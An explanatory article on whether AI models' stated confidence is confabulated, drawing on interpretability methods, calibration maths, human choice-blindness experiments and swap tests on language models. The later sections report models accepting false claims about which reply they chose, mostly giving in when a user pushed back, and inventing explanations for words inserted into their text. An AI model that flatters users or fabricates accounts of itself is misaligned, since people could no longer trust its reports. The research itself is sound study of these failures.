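# Testing whether AI models' stated confidence is confabulated

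## What would make a stated confidence a confabulation?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can state how sure they are of their answers. A model asked for the capital of Australia may answer "Canberra" and add that it is 90 percent sure. That figure is its stated confidence, usually called verbal or verbalized confidence in papers. Getting it takes one extra question and no access to the model's internals. If it is reliable, users can tell which answers to check, so some developers train models to state it accurately.

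The model could have produced the 90 in several ways, and the user would see the same sentence each time. The model may have had strong grounds for "Canberra" and weak ones for "Sydney". It may have judged the answer separately after producing it. Or it may have learned from its training text that questions about capitals are easy, and that people who give their confidence as a number often say 90.

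### From tokens to a number

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In an example from Keeling and Street's *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), a model asked who directed *Fight Club* may produce "David" and then, with "David" now part of its input, "Fincher". The model produces a stated confidence the same way, so if it gave "90", another draw might have given "80". This is one of Keeling and Street's reasons for doubting that a single such number measures anything inside the model.

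A model computes its probabilities from the text through a series of layers, typically a few dozen. At every token position, each layer takes in a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes on a revised list. The activations at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) points out, pasting a model's own answer back into its input recreates the activations it had while writing that answer. The model has no memory of answering beyond what it can recompute from the text.

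Token confidence is a separate measure of how sure a model is. It combines the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, for instance by averaging their logarithms. It is imperfect because it depends on the wording as well as the claim. If a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may get a low probability even when the model has no doubt about the claim. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) gave this as a reason for training a model to state its confidence instead, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*.

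### A causal definition

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, lists "grounding" among the conditions for introspection: a model's description of an internal state must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have brought a different description. Confabulation is the failure of this condition in a report that otherwise looks sincere. **The report would have been the same had the state it purports to describe been different.**

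A confabulated report can still be accurate. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model because it learned the sentence in training, not because it inspected its own architecture. Similarly, a model might state 90 percent confidence after every question about capitals and get nine in ten of them right. That figure matches its overall accuracy on capitals but gives no information specific to a single answer, such as Canberra.

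Some confabulations can be recognized from their content. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, including that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the account imitates those human writers give and has no relevant causal link to what happened inside the model. A stated confidence of "90 percent" contains no such impossible detail, so an experiment is needed to test whether it has that causal link.

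Confabulation differs from both lying and honest error. A liar has the state and misreports it, whereas a confabulator may have nothing to hide. A model makes an honest error if everything inside it favours the wrong answer "Sydney" and it says it is 90 percent sure of that answer. The model is overconfident, but its report matches its state. So evidence that a model is overconfident is not by itself evidence that it confabulates.

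The word has another use in AI research. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a confabulation as a confident factual error that no rewording of the question corrects. The paper takes the term from medicine, where it describes patients who fill gaps in memory with false stories without intending to deceive. That definition covers errors about the world, whereas this section is about speakers' errors about themselves, as in choice blindness, where people defend a choice that an experimenter has secretly swapped.

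### Changing the state

To test a claim about what a model would have said in a different state, an experimenter needs to put it in that state, or at least change the information it has. The simplest change is to the text. In a prefill, the experimenter writes words into the model's own turn, such as "Sydney" where the model would have answered "Canberra", and the model continues as if it had written them. The activations before the answer depend only on earlier text, so whatever inclined the model towards "Canberra" is still present when it states its confidence in "Sydney".

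Other methods change the model's internal activations. In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen direction to the activations and looks for a change in behaviour. To find a direction for text in capital letters, Lindsey recorded the activations on a prompt written in capitals and subtracted those on a control prompt. Subtracting the activations for answers that a model rated low from those for answers it rated high gives a direction for confidence. Patching replaces the activations at one place with activations recorded there in another run. If the other run concerned a different question, the patch is an activation swap. The experimenter takes activations from an answer with a low rating, inserts them after an answer with a high one, and checks whether the model then gives a low rating. Experimenters often do this at the post-answer position, the token just after the answer.

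A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations without changing them. It predicts some fact, such as whether the answer will be right, from a weighted sum of those activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it or that the information is about the model. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five small Qwen2.5 models to predict, before any answer, whether ten sampled answers would disagree with one another. On factual questions, the probes worked from very early layers. But at the layer where they first became informative, a classifier given only the words of the question did better in nine cases out of eleven. Deeper in the network, the best probe beat the word classifier in all eleven,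 though picking the best of 21 depths somewhat overstates the probe's performance.

### Three accounts of the number

**Stated confidence could be a readout of the evidence behind the answer.** In research on human and animal decisions, first-order confidence comes straight from the signals that drove the choice. For a language model, Kumaran and colleagues take this to mean that stated confidence is token confidence put into words. If so, the two should agree question by question. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found rank correlations of only 0.13 to 0.38 between them in four models of that time. When the questions were sorted into ten groups by token confidence, the correlation between group averages was 0.75 or more in six of eight comparisons. The two measures therefore shared a trend but often diverged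 on individual questions. Some of that divergence is an artefact, because the models could only say "certain" or "uncertain", and a two-valued report cannot closely follow a continuous measure. An answer might also rest on evidence that token confidence does not capture.

Second-order confidence comes from **a separate evaluation of the answer**, which draws on partly different information. This evaluation can catch a mistake after the model has committed to it, which a pure readout cannot do. It might run automatically as the answer ends, with the result stored until somebody asks, or it might run only on request.

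A replaced answer is the hard case for the definition. Suppose an experimenter replaces the model's answer, "Canberra", with "Sydney", and the stated confidence falls from 90 to 30. The confidence should fall, because the new answer is worse. But the model never arrived at "Sydney", so the 30 can't describe how sure it was when it chose that answer. Read as a record of that sureness, the 30 is a confabulation, though it is also an estimate that the answer is right, based on a real computation about that answer. "I am 30 percent sure" allows both readings. The estimate is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust the answer, and it would be odd to dismiss it as made up, but it may be worth very little to someone who wants to know whether models can report on their own processing.

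A model can also evaluate its answer in its written reasoning. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model for its confidence with and without written reasoning before the answer. Without reasoning, the stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, it distinguished them quite well, even on factual questions where the reasoning did not make the answers more accurate. Podolak and Verma suggest that the stated confidence summarises the alternatives that came up during the reasoning. Such a summary does depend on something the model did, but anyone can read what it did in the written reasoning.

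A stated confidence may be **a learned story**, in which the number comes from the type of question, the wording of the request and habit. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) shows how easily this can pass for self-knowledge. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor of its errors can do well by recognising history questions. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by luck than open ones, so a predictor can also use the question's format. Neither shortcut requires any information about whether the model knows the particular fact.

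Evidence of habit is easy to find. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics questions from three models. In each model, fewer than 5 percent of answers came with a confidence below 50 percent, and the numbers clustered at a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong. As for wording, Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a decision to answer or pass, with one point for a right answer and a loss of two for a wrong one. The three measures barely correlated (0.13, -0.07 and 0.25). Under that scoring, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed in more than a quarter of the cases where they had put their confidence at 90 or higher.

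Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace stated confidence to training data. For each stated confidence, they retrieved training documents that resembled the question and answer, and others that resembled the request for a confidence and the number given. They then estimated which group had more influence on the output. In the open model OLMo2-13B, the documents about confidence had more influence more often. The ratio of cases where the question-and-answer documents had more influence to cases where the confidence documents did was 0.78. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 1.42, so the question-and-answer documents had more influence more often. These ratios barely changed when Xia and colleagues left the stated number out of the calculation. They interpret this as robustness, but it also suggests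 that the method does little to explain why a model's stated confidence was 90 rather than 60.

A stated confidence can be only partly grounded. For example, a model might start from the 90 it usually gives and go lower when some internal signal is weak.

### Why good calibration cannot decide

The usual test of stated confidence is calibration: of the answers given with 70 percent confidence, 70 percent should be right. To compute the expected calibration error, or ECE, one sorts N answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its number of answers n_b:

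ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share right in b − average confidence in b|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Kumaran and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

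Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, getting 90 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones right. Two reporters state confidence in its answers. One has only the question. The other also has an internal signal that splits the hard answers into two equal groups, one 70 percent right and the other 10 percent right.

| Answers | Share of all | Right | Question-only reporter says | Reporter with the signal says |
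|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| Hard, signal high | 25% | 70% | 40 | 70 |
| Hard, signal low | 25% | 10% | 40 | 10 |

Both reporters have an ECE of exactly zero. When the question-only reporter says 40, it is right 40 percent of the time, because 70 and 10 average to 40. But only the reporter with the signal uses any information about the particular answer. The question-only reporter would say 40 whatever had happened inside the model, which fits the definition of confabulation. A reporter that always said 65, the overall percentage of right answers, would also have an ECE of zero. Wang and colleagues make the same point about constant confidence in general.

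Statisticians call this problem grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates it with a cancer test. The test's score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but the people who receive that score include one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20 percent do.

AUROC helps only somewhat in telling the two reporters apart. In the example, the reporter with the signal scores 0.86 and the question-only reporter scores 0.77. A reporter with no information about the answer can therefore score far above guessing just because some questions are harder than others. In this invented case, it even scores above Gemma's measured 0.71. The gap is wider among the hard questions alone, where the scores are 0.81 and 0.50. With real data, however, the researcher isn't given the right grouping of questions, and a question-only reporter with finer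 categories would score higher still.

Real systems come close to both reporters. When Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic, they set the target for each answer to the model's accuracy on that type of question. They acknowledged that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3. A model that learned those targets perfectly would be the question-only reporter. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar contrast on 842 questions where they could compare stated confidence, converted to probabilities, with agreement among sampled answers. Stated confidence looked better calibrated because it stayed near the average, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.070, but it was only half as good at separating groups of answers with different success rates.

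A model whose stated confidence draws on an internal signal could still be confabulating. That signal could be the evidence that produced the answer or a later judgement of the finished answer. If both ranked the answers the same way, every score would be the same. To tell them apart, an experiment must change the answer while preserving the evidence for the original choice, or change the activations while keeping the text the same.

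## What did swapping people's choices reveal?

Psychologists faced this problem with people long before it arose with language models. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid in a row, was best. About 40 percent picked the pair on the far right and only 12 percent the pair on the far left, so position affected the choice. Yet no shopper mentioned position. They praised the knit or the weave, and when the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly all of them said no. In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Strandberg (2020) recounts in *The malleability of political attitudes*, people watched a film beside noisy building work. They said the noise had spoiled the film, but they rated it as highly as people who had watched in quiet.

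Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices using general ideas about why people choose things, and mistake this for introspection. The stocking experiment doesn't prove this about any single shopper. A quarter of the shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair by chance, so we can't tell which shoppers the position influenced. And a shopper who handled the pairs from left to right may have felt that the last was the softest, in which case "it was softer" was a true report of the immediate cause of the choice.

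Nisbett and Wilson also proposed a general test, under which people have inside knowledge of their reasons only if they explain their own behaviour better than observers who know just the situation. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) write in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that this line of research stalled, partly because the accuracy of a report does not reveal where it came from. By then, the same group had found a way to catch people explaining choices they had not made.

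### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a method from stage magic. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, a card showing the opposite face was hidden behind each photograph, and the experimenter slid the hidden card over instead, covering the real choice with a sleeve. The participant picked up a picture of the face they had rejected and explained why they had chosen it.

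Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces, with swaps on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth. Some had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. The analysis excluded two people who saw through a badly performed trick, leaving 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these (13 percent) at the time. Afterwards, an interviewer asked increasingly pointed questions and described such an experiment as a hypothetical. Of those who had missed every swap, 84 percent said they would have noticed. The interviewer then revealed the trick and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed pick out the swapped faces. Counting these later claims, participants detected at most 26 percent of the swaps.

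People were no better at detecting swaps when the two faces looked less alike. They detected more swaps with unlimited time, but even then they caught no more than 27 percent of swaps between dissimilar faces as they happened.

Raters who did not know which choices were real then compared the explanations. Explanations of swapped choices were no shorter than those of real ones, and were as detailed, emotional and certain. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5 percent of those explanations.

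The content of the explanations is better evidence of confabulation than their tone. Some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had. Only these explanations are proven confabulation, because those features cannot have been reasons for the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman, which shows that the original choice sometimes still shaped what people said. Many mentioned things that would suit either face.

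In their 2006 study, Johansson and colleagues looked for subtler traces of the swaps by counting words and pauses in 391 explanations, some of which the experimenter had drawn out to a full minute. In short explanations, hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think" made up 6.0 percent of the words about real choices and 6.5 percent after swaps, a difference well within chance. In long explanations, people used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen. These were the only two significant differences among roughly fifty comparisons, about as many as chance would produce, and neither appeared in the 2005 recordings.

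### Jam, opinions and spoken words

*Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) comes closest to the question about stated confidence, because shoppers rated their confidence after the swap. In a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, 180 customers each compared two jams and two teas. The jars had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, so an experimenter could turn them over and give customers a second taste of the jam they had liked less while they explained their choice. Customers noticed about 14 percent of the swaps at once. The total rose to a third when it included customers who later claimed to have noticed and those who only remarked that the taste or smell had changed. Customers who were promised a jar or packet of whatever they chose did not notice more of the swaps.

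After explaining their choice, customers rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10, averaging 8.0 for both products. **Customers who had missed a swap were not significantly less confident than customers whose choice had not been swapped.** They also rated the two products as easy to tell apart, even though they had missed the swap.

This null result has limits. The ratings varied widely and each comparison rested on about 140 trials, so a drop of half a point could have gone undetected. The comparison also left out everyone who objected on the spot, who may have had the clearest sense of what they had chosen. Finally, a preference for cinnamon-apple jam has no correct answer, so confidence in it is only about oneself, whereas being 90 percent sure that Canberra is Australia's capital also involves a claim about Australia.

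People can be choice-blind about their moral opinions too. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two statements that participants had rated on a questionnaire about moral principles or current moral issues, but left the ratings unchanged. 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversed position as their own when discussing their answers.

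Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested how such a swap affects opinions. In two experiments with 140 and 232 participants, people marked on a tablet how far they agreed with political proposals. The software then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read their answers back, while the other half also argued for them. Participants corrected about half of the false answers. When they accepted one, their opinion tended to shift toward it. A week later, participants' views were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answer for 41 percent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 percent in the second, compared with 12 and 17 percent for unaltered answers.

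The change lasted in both groups, so arguing was not what made it last, but arguing did seem to make it larger. Adding up the estimates from the combined data, people who accepted a false answer without arguing had moved about 20 points on a 100-point scale shortly afterwards and 10 points after a week, compared with about 30 and 20 for those who argued. But these figures cover only the false answers that people accepted, and people who had to argue corrected about ten percentage points more of the false answers. The ones they still accepted may have involved weaker opinions, which are easier to move. Across all the false answers, corrected or not, arguing added only about 3 points in each experiment, which could be chance. People who accepted a false answer did not change their minds more if they argued for longer, but among those who corrected it, opinions moved further towards the false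 answer the longer they had spent on it.

In all these studies the experimenter changed something other than the participant's own words. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) changed the words themselves in *Speakers' Acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange Indicates That We Use Auditory Feedback to Specify the Meaning of What We Say*. Participants wearing headphones named the colours in which words appeared on a screen. On some trials they said one colour and heard their own recorded voice say another. With the best timing, participants missed two thirds of these exchanges, and in 85 percent of the missed cases they took the inserted word to be one they had said themselves. Lind and colleagues infer that speakers partly learn what they have said by listening. The method is the nearest human counterpart to a prefill, but it depends on short words and close timing, so it provides little evidence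 about longer speech.

### Mistaken report or changed mind?

Philosophers have offered two readings of choice blindness. On the **choice error** reading, a woman who chose face A but then defends face B still prefers A and is wrong about her own choice. On the **choice change** reading, seeing B presented as her choice has made her prefer it. "I prefer B" is then true, and her mistake is to think she preferred B all along.

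These readings predict different things if she gets to choose again. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 participants chose between the same pairs of faces twice, with swaps only in the first round. After a real choice, people picked the same face again 93 percent of the time. That fell to 57 percent after a swap, and to 44 percent when they had not detected the swap. So in more than half the undetected cases, they chose the face they had originally rejected.

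That is strong evidence that preferences had changed by the second round, but weaker evidence that they had already changed when participants explained their choices. By the second round, participants had defended the swapped-in face and rated its attractiveness, so the new preference may have produced their reasons or resulted from giving them. Choice error is also still possible for the 44 percent who went back to their first choice.

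The same ambiguity arose when "Sydney" replaced a model's "Canberra". Under choice change, a person's report can depend on a real present state and still be a confabulation about the past. For example, a person may have good grounds for saying "I like her" but not for saying "I chose her because she smiled". An experimenter testing whether people report their states accurately therefore has to specify which state and when.

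### Noticing without saying so

Both readings assume that participants missed the swap. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured participants' pupils in two choice-blindness experiments and found that they widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant reported the change. Pupils also widen when a choice has a surprising outcome, as de Gee, Correa and colleagues (2021) describe in *Pupil Dilation and the Slow Wave ERP Reflect Surprise about Choice Outcome*. Grassi and colleagues call their result conclusive evidence of covert detection, meaning that participants detected changes they did not report.

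The pupil evidence shows that participants registered the mismatch at some level, but not that they consciously noticed it and kept quiet, since pupils can respond to a surprise that never reaches awareness. Participants in the 2005 experiment showed surprise, and sometimes disbelief, when they learned of the trick, which is hard to explain if they had noticed the swap and stayed silent out of politeness. If they registered the mismatch without awareness, the case for confabulation is stronger in one respect, because they retained a trace of their original choice but gave their explanation without using it.

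Whether people report a swap also depends on how much they trust the experimenter. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, staged a computer crash partway through a face experiment with 77 students. An actor playing the experimenter then fixed it either confidently or with obvious difficulty. Students reported the next swap 44 percent of the time if the actor had seemed incompetent and 11 percent if he had seemed competent, compared with 13 percent in a control group without a crash. By the last swap, the difference was no longer significant. Two further experiments, one of them online with 442 people, planted doubts about the researchers beforehand and found a similar effect on the first swap only.

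Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a faint error signal, which people report only when it passes some threshold, and that people who assume experimenters don't make mistakes set this threshold high. In the two further experiments, people who doubted the researchers also raised slightly more false alarms on trials with no swap, so part of the effect was a greater readiness to report a problem. Marchant and colleagues also cite Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), who found that detection rose from 33 to 80 percent when an interviewer guided people back through the experience of choosing. Detection rates therefore depend on the situation, including how people are questioned, and are not a fixed measure of how little people know about their choices.

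### Changing how sure people say they were

Researchers have also altered confidence directly. In *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"* (1998), Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed people a security video of a gunman and asked them to identify him from a set of photographs that did not include him, so everyone who picked someone was wrong. Some of these witnesses then heard that they had identified the suspect, others heard that the suspect was someone else, and a third group heard nothing. When asked how certain they had been at the time, witnesses who had heard the confirmation remembered being more certain than the others did. They also remembered a better view of the gunman and a quicker decision.

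Choice change cannot explain this result. The witnesses were asked how certain they had been before the experimenter spoke, and the feedback they heard was assigned at random. The difference between the groups' reports therefore came from the feedback, not from their original certainty. The effect was just as strong among witnesses who denied that the feedback had influenced them. It was smaller among witnesses who had stated their certainty before hearing the feedback, perhaps because they could remember their earlier answer. The result shows that later information can change people's memory of how certain they were without their noticing. It does not show that such memories are entirely invented, since the original feeling may also have contributed.

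### One signal or two

Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw (2017) modelled first-order and second-order confidence mathematically in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. Suppose someone must judge whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. In a first-order model, one noisy internal signal determines both the choice and the confidence. If the signal favours right, the person answers "right", and the more strongly it favours right, the more confident they are. Confidence in a choice between two equally likely options then cannot fall below 50 percent, because the person always picks the option the signal favours.

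In a second-order model, one signal drives the choice and another, partly independent, evaluates it. The evaluator also takes the choice itself into account:

confidence = P(choice is right | evaluator's signal, choice made)

The choice counts as evidence because it carries information about the signal that drove it. In an invented example, the correct answer is +1 for right or −1 for left, with equal chances. The signal that drives the choice and the evaluator's signal each equal the correct answer plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the two noises have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the evaluator's signal is −1, which favours left. On that signal alone, "right" has a 12 percent chance of being correct. If the person has just chosen "right", the other signal must have favoured right, so the chance rises to 35 percent. If the person has chosen "left" instead, their confidence in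 "left" is 93 percent.

The same formula applies to a swap. Suppose someone chooses "left" and then comes to believe that they chose "right". Their confidence falls from 93 percent to 35 percent because the evaluator still favours left. It does not fall to 12 percent, because they treat a choice they never made as evidence. A second-order evaluator can therefore be partly right and partly deceived about a swapped answer.

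By this reasoning, confidence should have dropped in the supermarket, but Hall and colleagues found no drop. Customers whose evaluation clashed with the swapped jam may have objected and left the comparison. Alternatively, customers' preferences may already have changed, or the second taste may have given them little information for judging the jam. The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations. Another experiment suggests that people use their own actions as evidence about what they chose. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that when people reached an outcome they had wanted by an incorrect action, they rejected it with very high confidence.

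Brain stimulation tests more directly whether choice and confidence share a signal. In *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, Fetsch and colleagues (2014) stimulated a motion-sensitive part of the visual cortex in monkeys that were judging moving dots. The monkeys could sometimes opt out of a judgement when they were unsure. Stimulation shifted their judgements and their confidence together, much as a change in the dots would have done. We would expect this if judgement and confidence depend on the same evidence, at least at that early stage.

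Other interventions have changed people's confidence without changing their accuracy. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* (2015), Fleming and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Pulses aimed at the response a person had not chosen lowered confidence in correct answers. This happened even when the person had already responded, so confidence was not yet settled at the time of the answer. In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (2016), Cortese and colleagues rewarded people for producing brain activity that resembled high or low confidence, and participants' confidence ratings rose or fell accordingly.

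The best-known result of this kind is in doubt. Rounis and colleagues (2010) reported that magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, made people's ratings worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, while accuracy stayed the same. Bor and colleagues (2017) tried twice to reproduce the effect and failed. The effect returned when they included participants they had excluded because they considered their data unsuitable for the analysis, which they took as a sign that the original finding was an artefact. Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018) replied that the exclusions had mainly made a real effect harder to detect. The role of the prefrontal cortex therefore remains open, but the premotor and neurofeedback results do not depend on it.

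Even a reliable effect on confidence alone has two interpretations. The pulse may have made the person less sure, in which case a lower rating is an accurate report. Or it may have changed the rating without changing how sure the person was. Since the rating is the main evidence of how sure someone is, stimulation experiments have trouble distinguishing these possibilities.

### How far a swap can take the argument

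Swaps show that people can sincerely explain a choice they didn't make, but not how often they explain their real choices in the same way. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical possibility. Because people give such similar reasons for real and swapped choices, confabulation may be the norm, and researchers would need to argue for truthful reporting rather than assume it.

The likeness is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it. When there is no swap, participants are holding a photo of the face they chose, so someone who remembers what drew them to it and someone who makes up reasons by looking at it can both mention her eyes. Similarly, if a man looks up his height in his medical file and somebody has altered it, he will confidently state the wrong height. This shows that he relies on the file instead of measuring himself each time, but the file may be correct on every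 other day.

To find out how much a report depends on the original choice, an experimenter has to vary the choice and hold everything else fixed. In the face experiment, that means comparing people who chose photograph A but were handed B with people who chose B and were handed B. If both groups give the same reasons and report the same confidence, the original choice made no difference to the report. Even then, the finding would apply only to people who missed the swap, under conditions designed to make them miss it.

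There is also evidence that people's reports of confidence can be informative. In the study by Strandberg and colleagues, participants rated how sure they were of each opinion before software altered any answers. In the second experiment, they accepted half of the false answers as their own. Their confidence had averaged 77 out of 100 for the opinions where they corrected the false answer and 58 for those where they accepted it. Confidence predicted which false answers they corrected even after allowing for how extreme the original opinion was.

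## Do models notice when their choice has been swapped?

A language model recomputes its activations from the text, so once an experimenter replaces "Canberra" with "Sydney" in a conversation, nothing of the old answer remains at that position. Unlike the model, a shopper who picks one jam and is handed another still has a memory of the first, even if she doesn't use it.

The original answer can still leave traces in the text before it, such as written reasoning that mentions Canberra. The model also tends to choose the same answer again. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. Models abandoned their supposed first answer more often when the experimenters had replaced it with a wrong one than when they saw their real one, though any competent reader would also reject a wrong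 answer more readily. This tendency is weak if the model was almost evenly split and happened to draw "Canberra". Unlike a person, who could remember the draw, the model has no record of it after the swap unless the result appears elsewhere in the text.

Experimenters can also change a model's internal record of a conversation without changing the transcript. The program running a model usually stores the results of computations on earlier tokens and uses them to process later ones. Experimenters can overwrite these stored results.

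| What the experimenter changes | What still points to the original answer |
|---|---|
| A later message misdescribes the answer | The answer itself, which stays in the transcript |
| The text of the answer | Earlier text and the tendency to choose the same answer again |
| Stored activations, with the text unchanged | The whole transcript |

### Telling a model it chose the other one

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested both people and models on pairs of chatbot replies, which developers pay people to compare when training chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked for their reasons. Participants missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 people objected to none. One person chose a reply that traced Lucifer's title "morning star"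 to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the swapped-in reply, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet.

The 91 percent figure is based on what people wrote, because a swap counted as detected only if the participant's written reasons said that this was the wrong reply. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Many may also have had no strong preference before the swap, since participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, and guessing would match them 50 percent of the time.

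Wu then gave 200 pairs to fifteen models. Each model chose a reply and explained why. Wu's next message calmly congratulated it on preferring the other reply and asked what made that one stronger. The model's real choice and its reasons stayed in the conversation, so this was like telling a shopper who is still holding her jam that she picked the other one. **Nine models accepted at most 1.5 percent of the false attributions, and the other six accepted between 4.1 and 33.0 percent.**

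In one pilot case, DeepSeek-V3 had chosen reply B and called reply A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear and criticized B. This reads just like the explanations people gave for faces they had rejected, but DeepSeek-V3 may have been agreeing with the user. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly, said the other reply was much better and suggested that the model reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent across thirteen models, with the other two excluded because of a coding error. These models had not lost track of their choice, because Wu had just restated it. Models may have accepted some of the false attributions out of the same readiness to agree, in which case the acceptance rates overstate how often they failed to notice.

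In another condition, Wu had the models first give only a label, "A" or "B", without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate for false attributions rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Only four of the fifteen models became significantly worse, though the paper's abstract presents the increase as general. One model improved, and six still rejected nearly every false attribution. Wu infers that some models had been comparing the user's claim with their own written reasons, while others went back to the two replies. But even a bare "B" contradicts the claim that the model chose A, so DeepSeek-R1 accepted false claims despite having evidence against them in the conversation.

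### Is rereading a form of self-knowledge?

The models that corrected Wu could have done so just by reading the conversation, as could anyone else with the transcript. Lindsey would not count this as introspection, because his definition requires a state to influence the report inside the model, not through words the model has already produced.

Information a model gets from the record of its earlier answers is still information about itself, like what a person learns from checking their diary, and it makes the model harder to mislead. But it reveals little about stated confidence. If a model gave its confidence as 90 and later reports this correctly, the 90 may still have been a guess. To find out whether a model has any information about itself beyond the record, experimenters have to falsify the record.

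### Replacing the words

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested this by swapping words while the models were still writing. Nineteen open models answered simple factual questions, and each time one wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf". Asked for the capital of Australia, one model wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra" and then corrected itself to Canberra. Models remarked that a word was out of place in 1 to 46 percent of replies, depending on the model, but said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1 percent. They usually blamed a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. When the program inserted "Rowboat" into one model's answer about the days of the week, the model apologised and said it had meant to say "That's all!", which is a small confabulation because the model had not made the mistake.

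In all nineteen models, the tokens after a replacement were on average less predictable to the model than those in an undisturbed answer. Cetoli interprets this as evidence that every model registered the interference internally. But a strange word makes the text after it harder to predict no matter who wrote it, so the result shows only that the models processed the strange word. The models were also unlikely to report the tampering accurately, because nobody had told them it was possible and the program kept replacing "the" in their attempts to explain.

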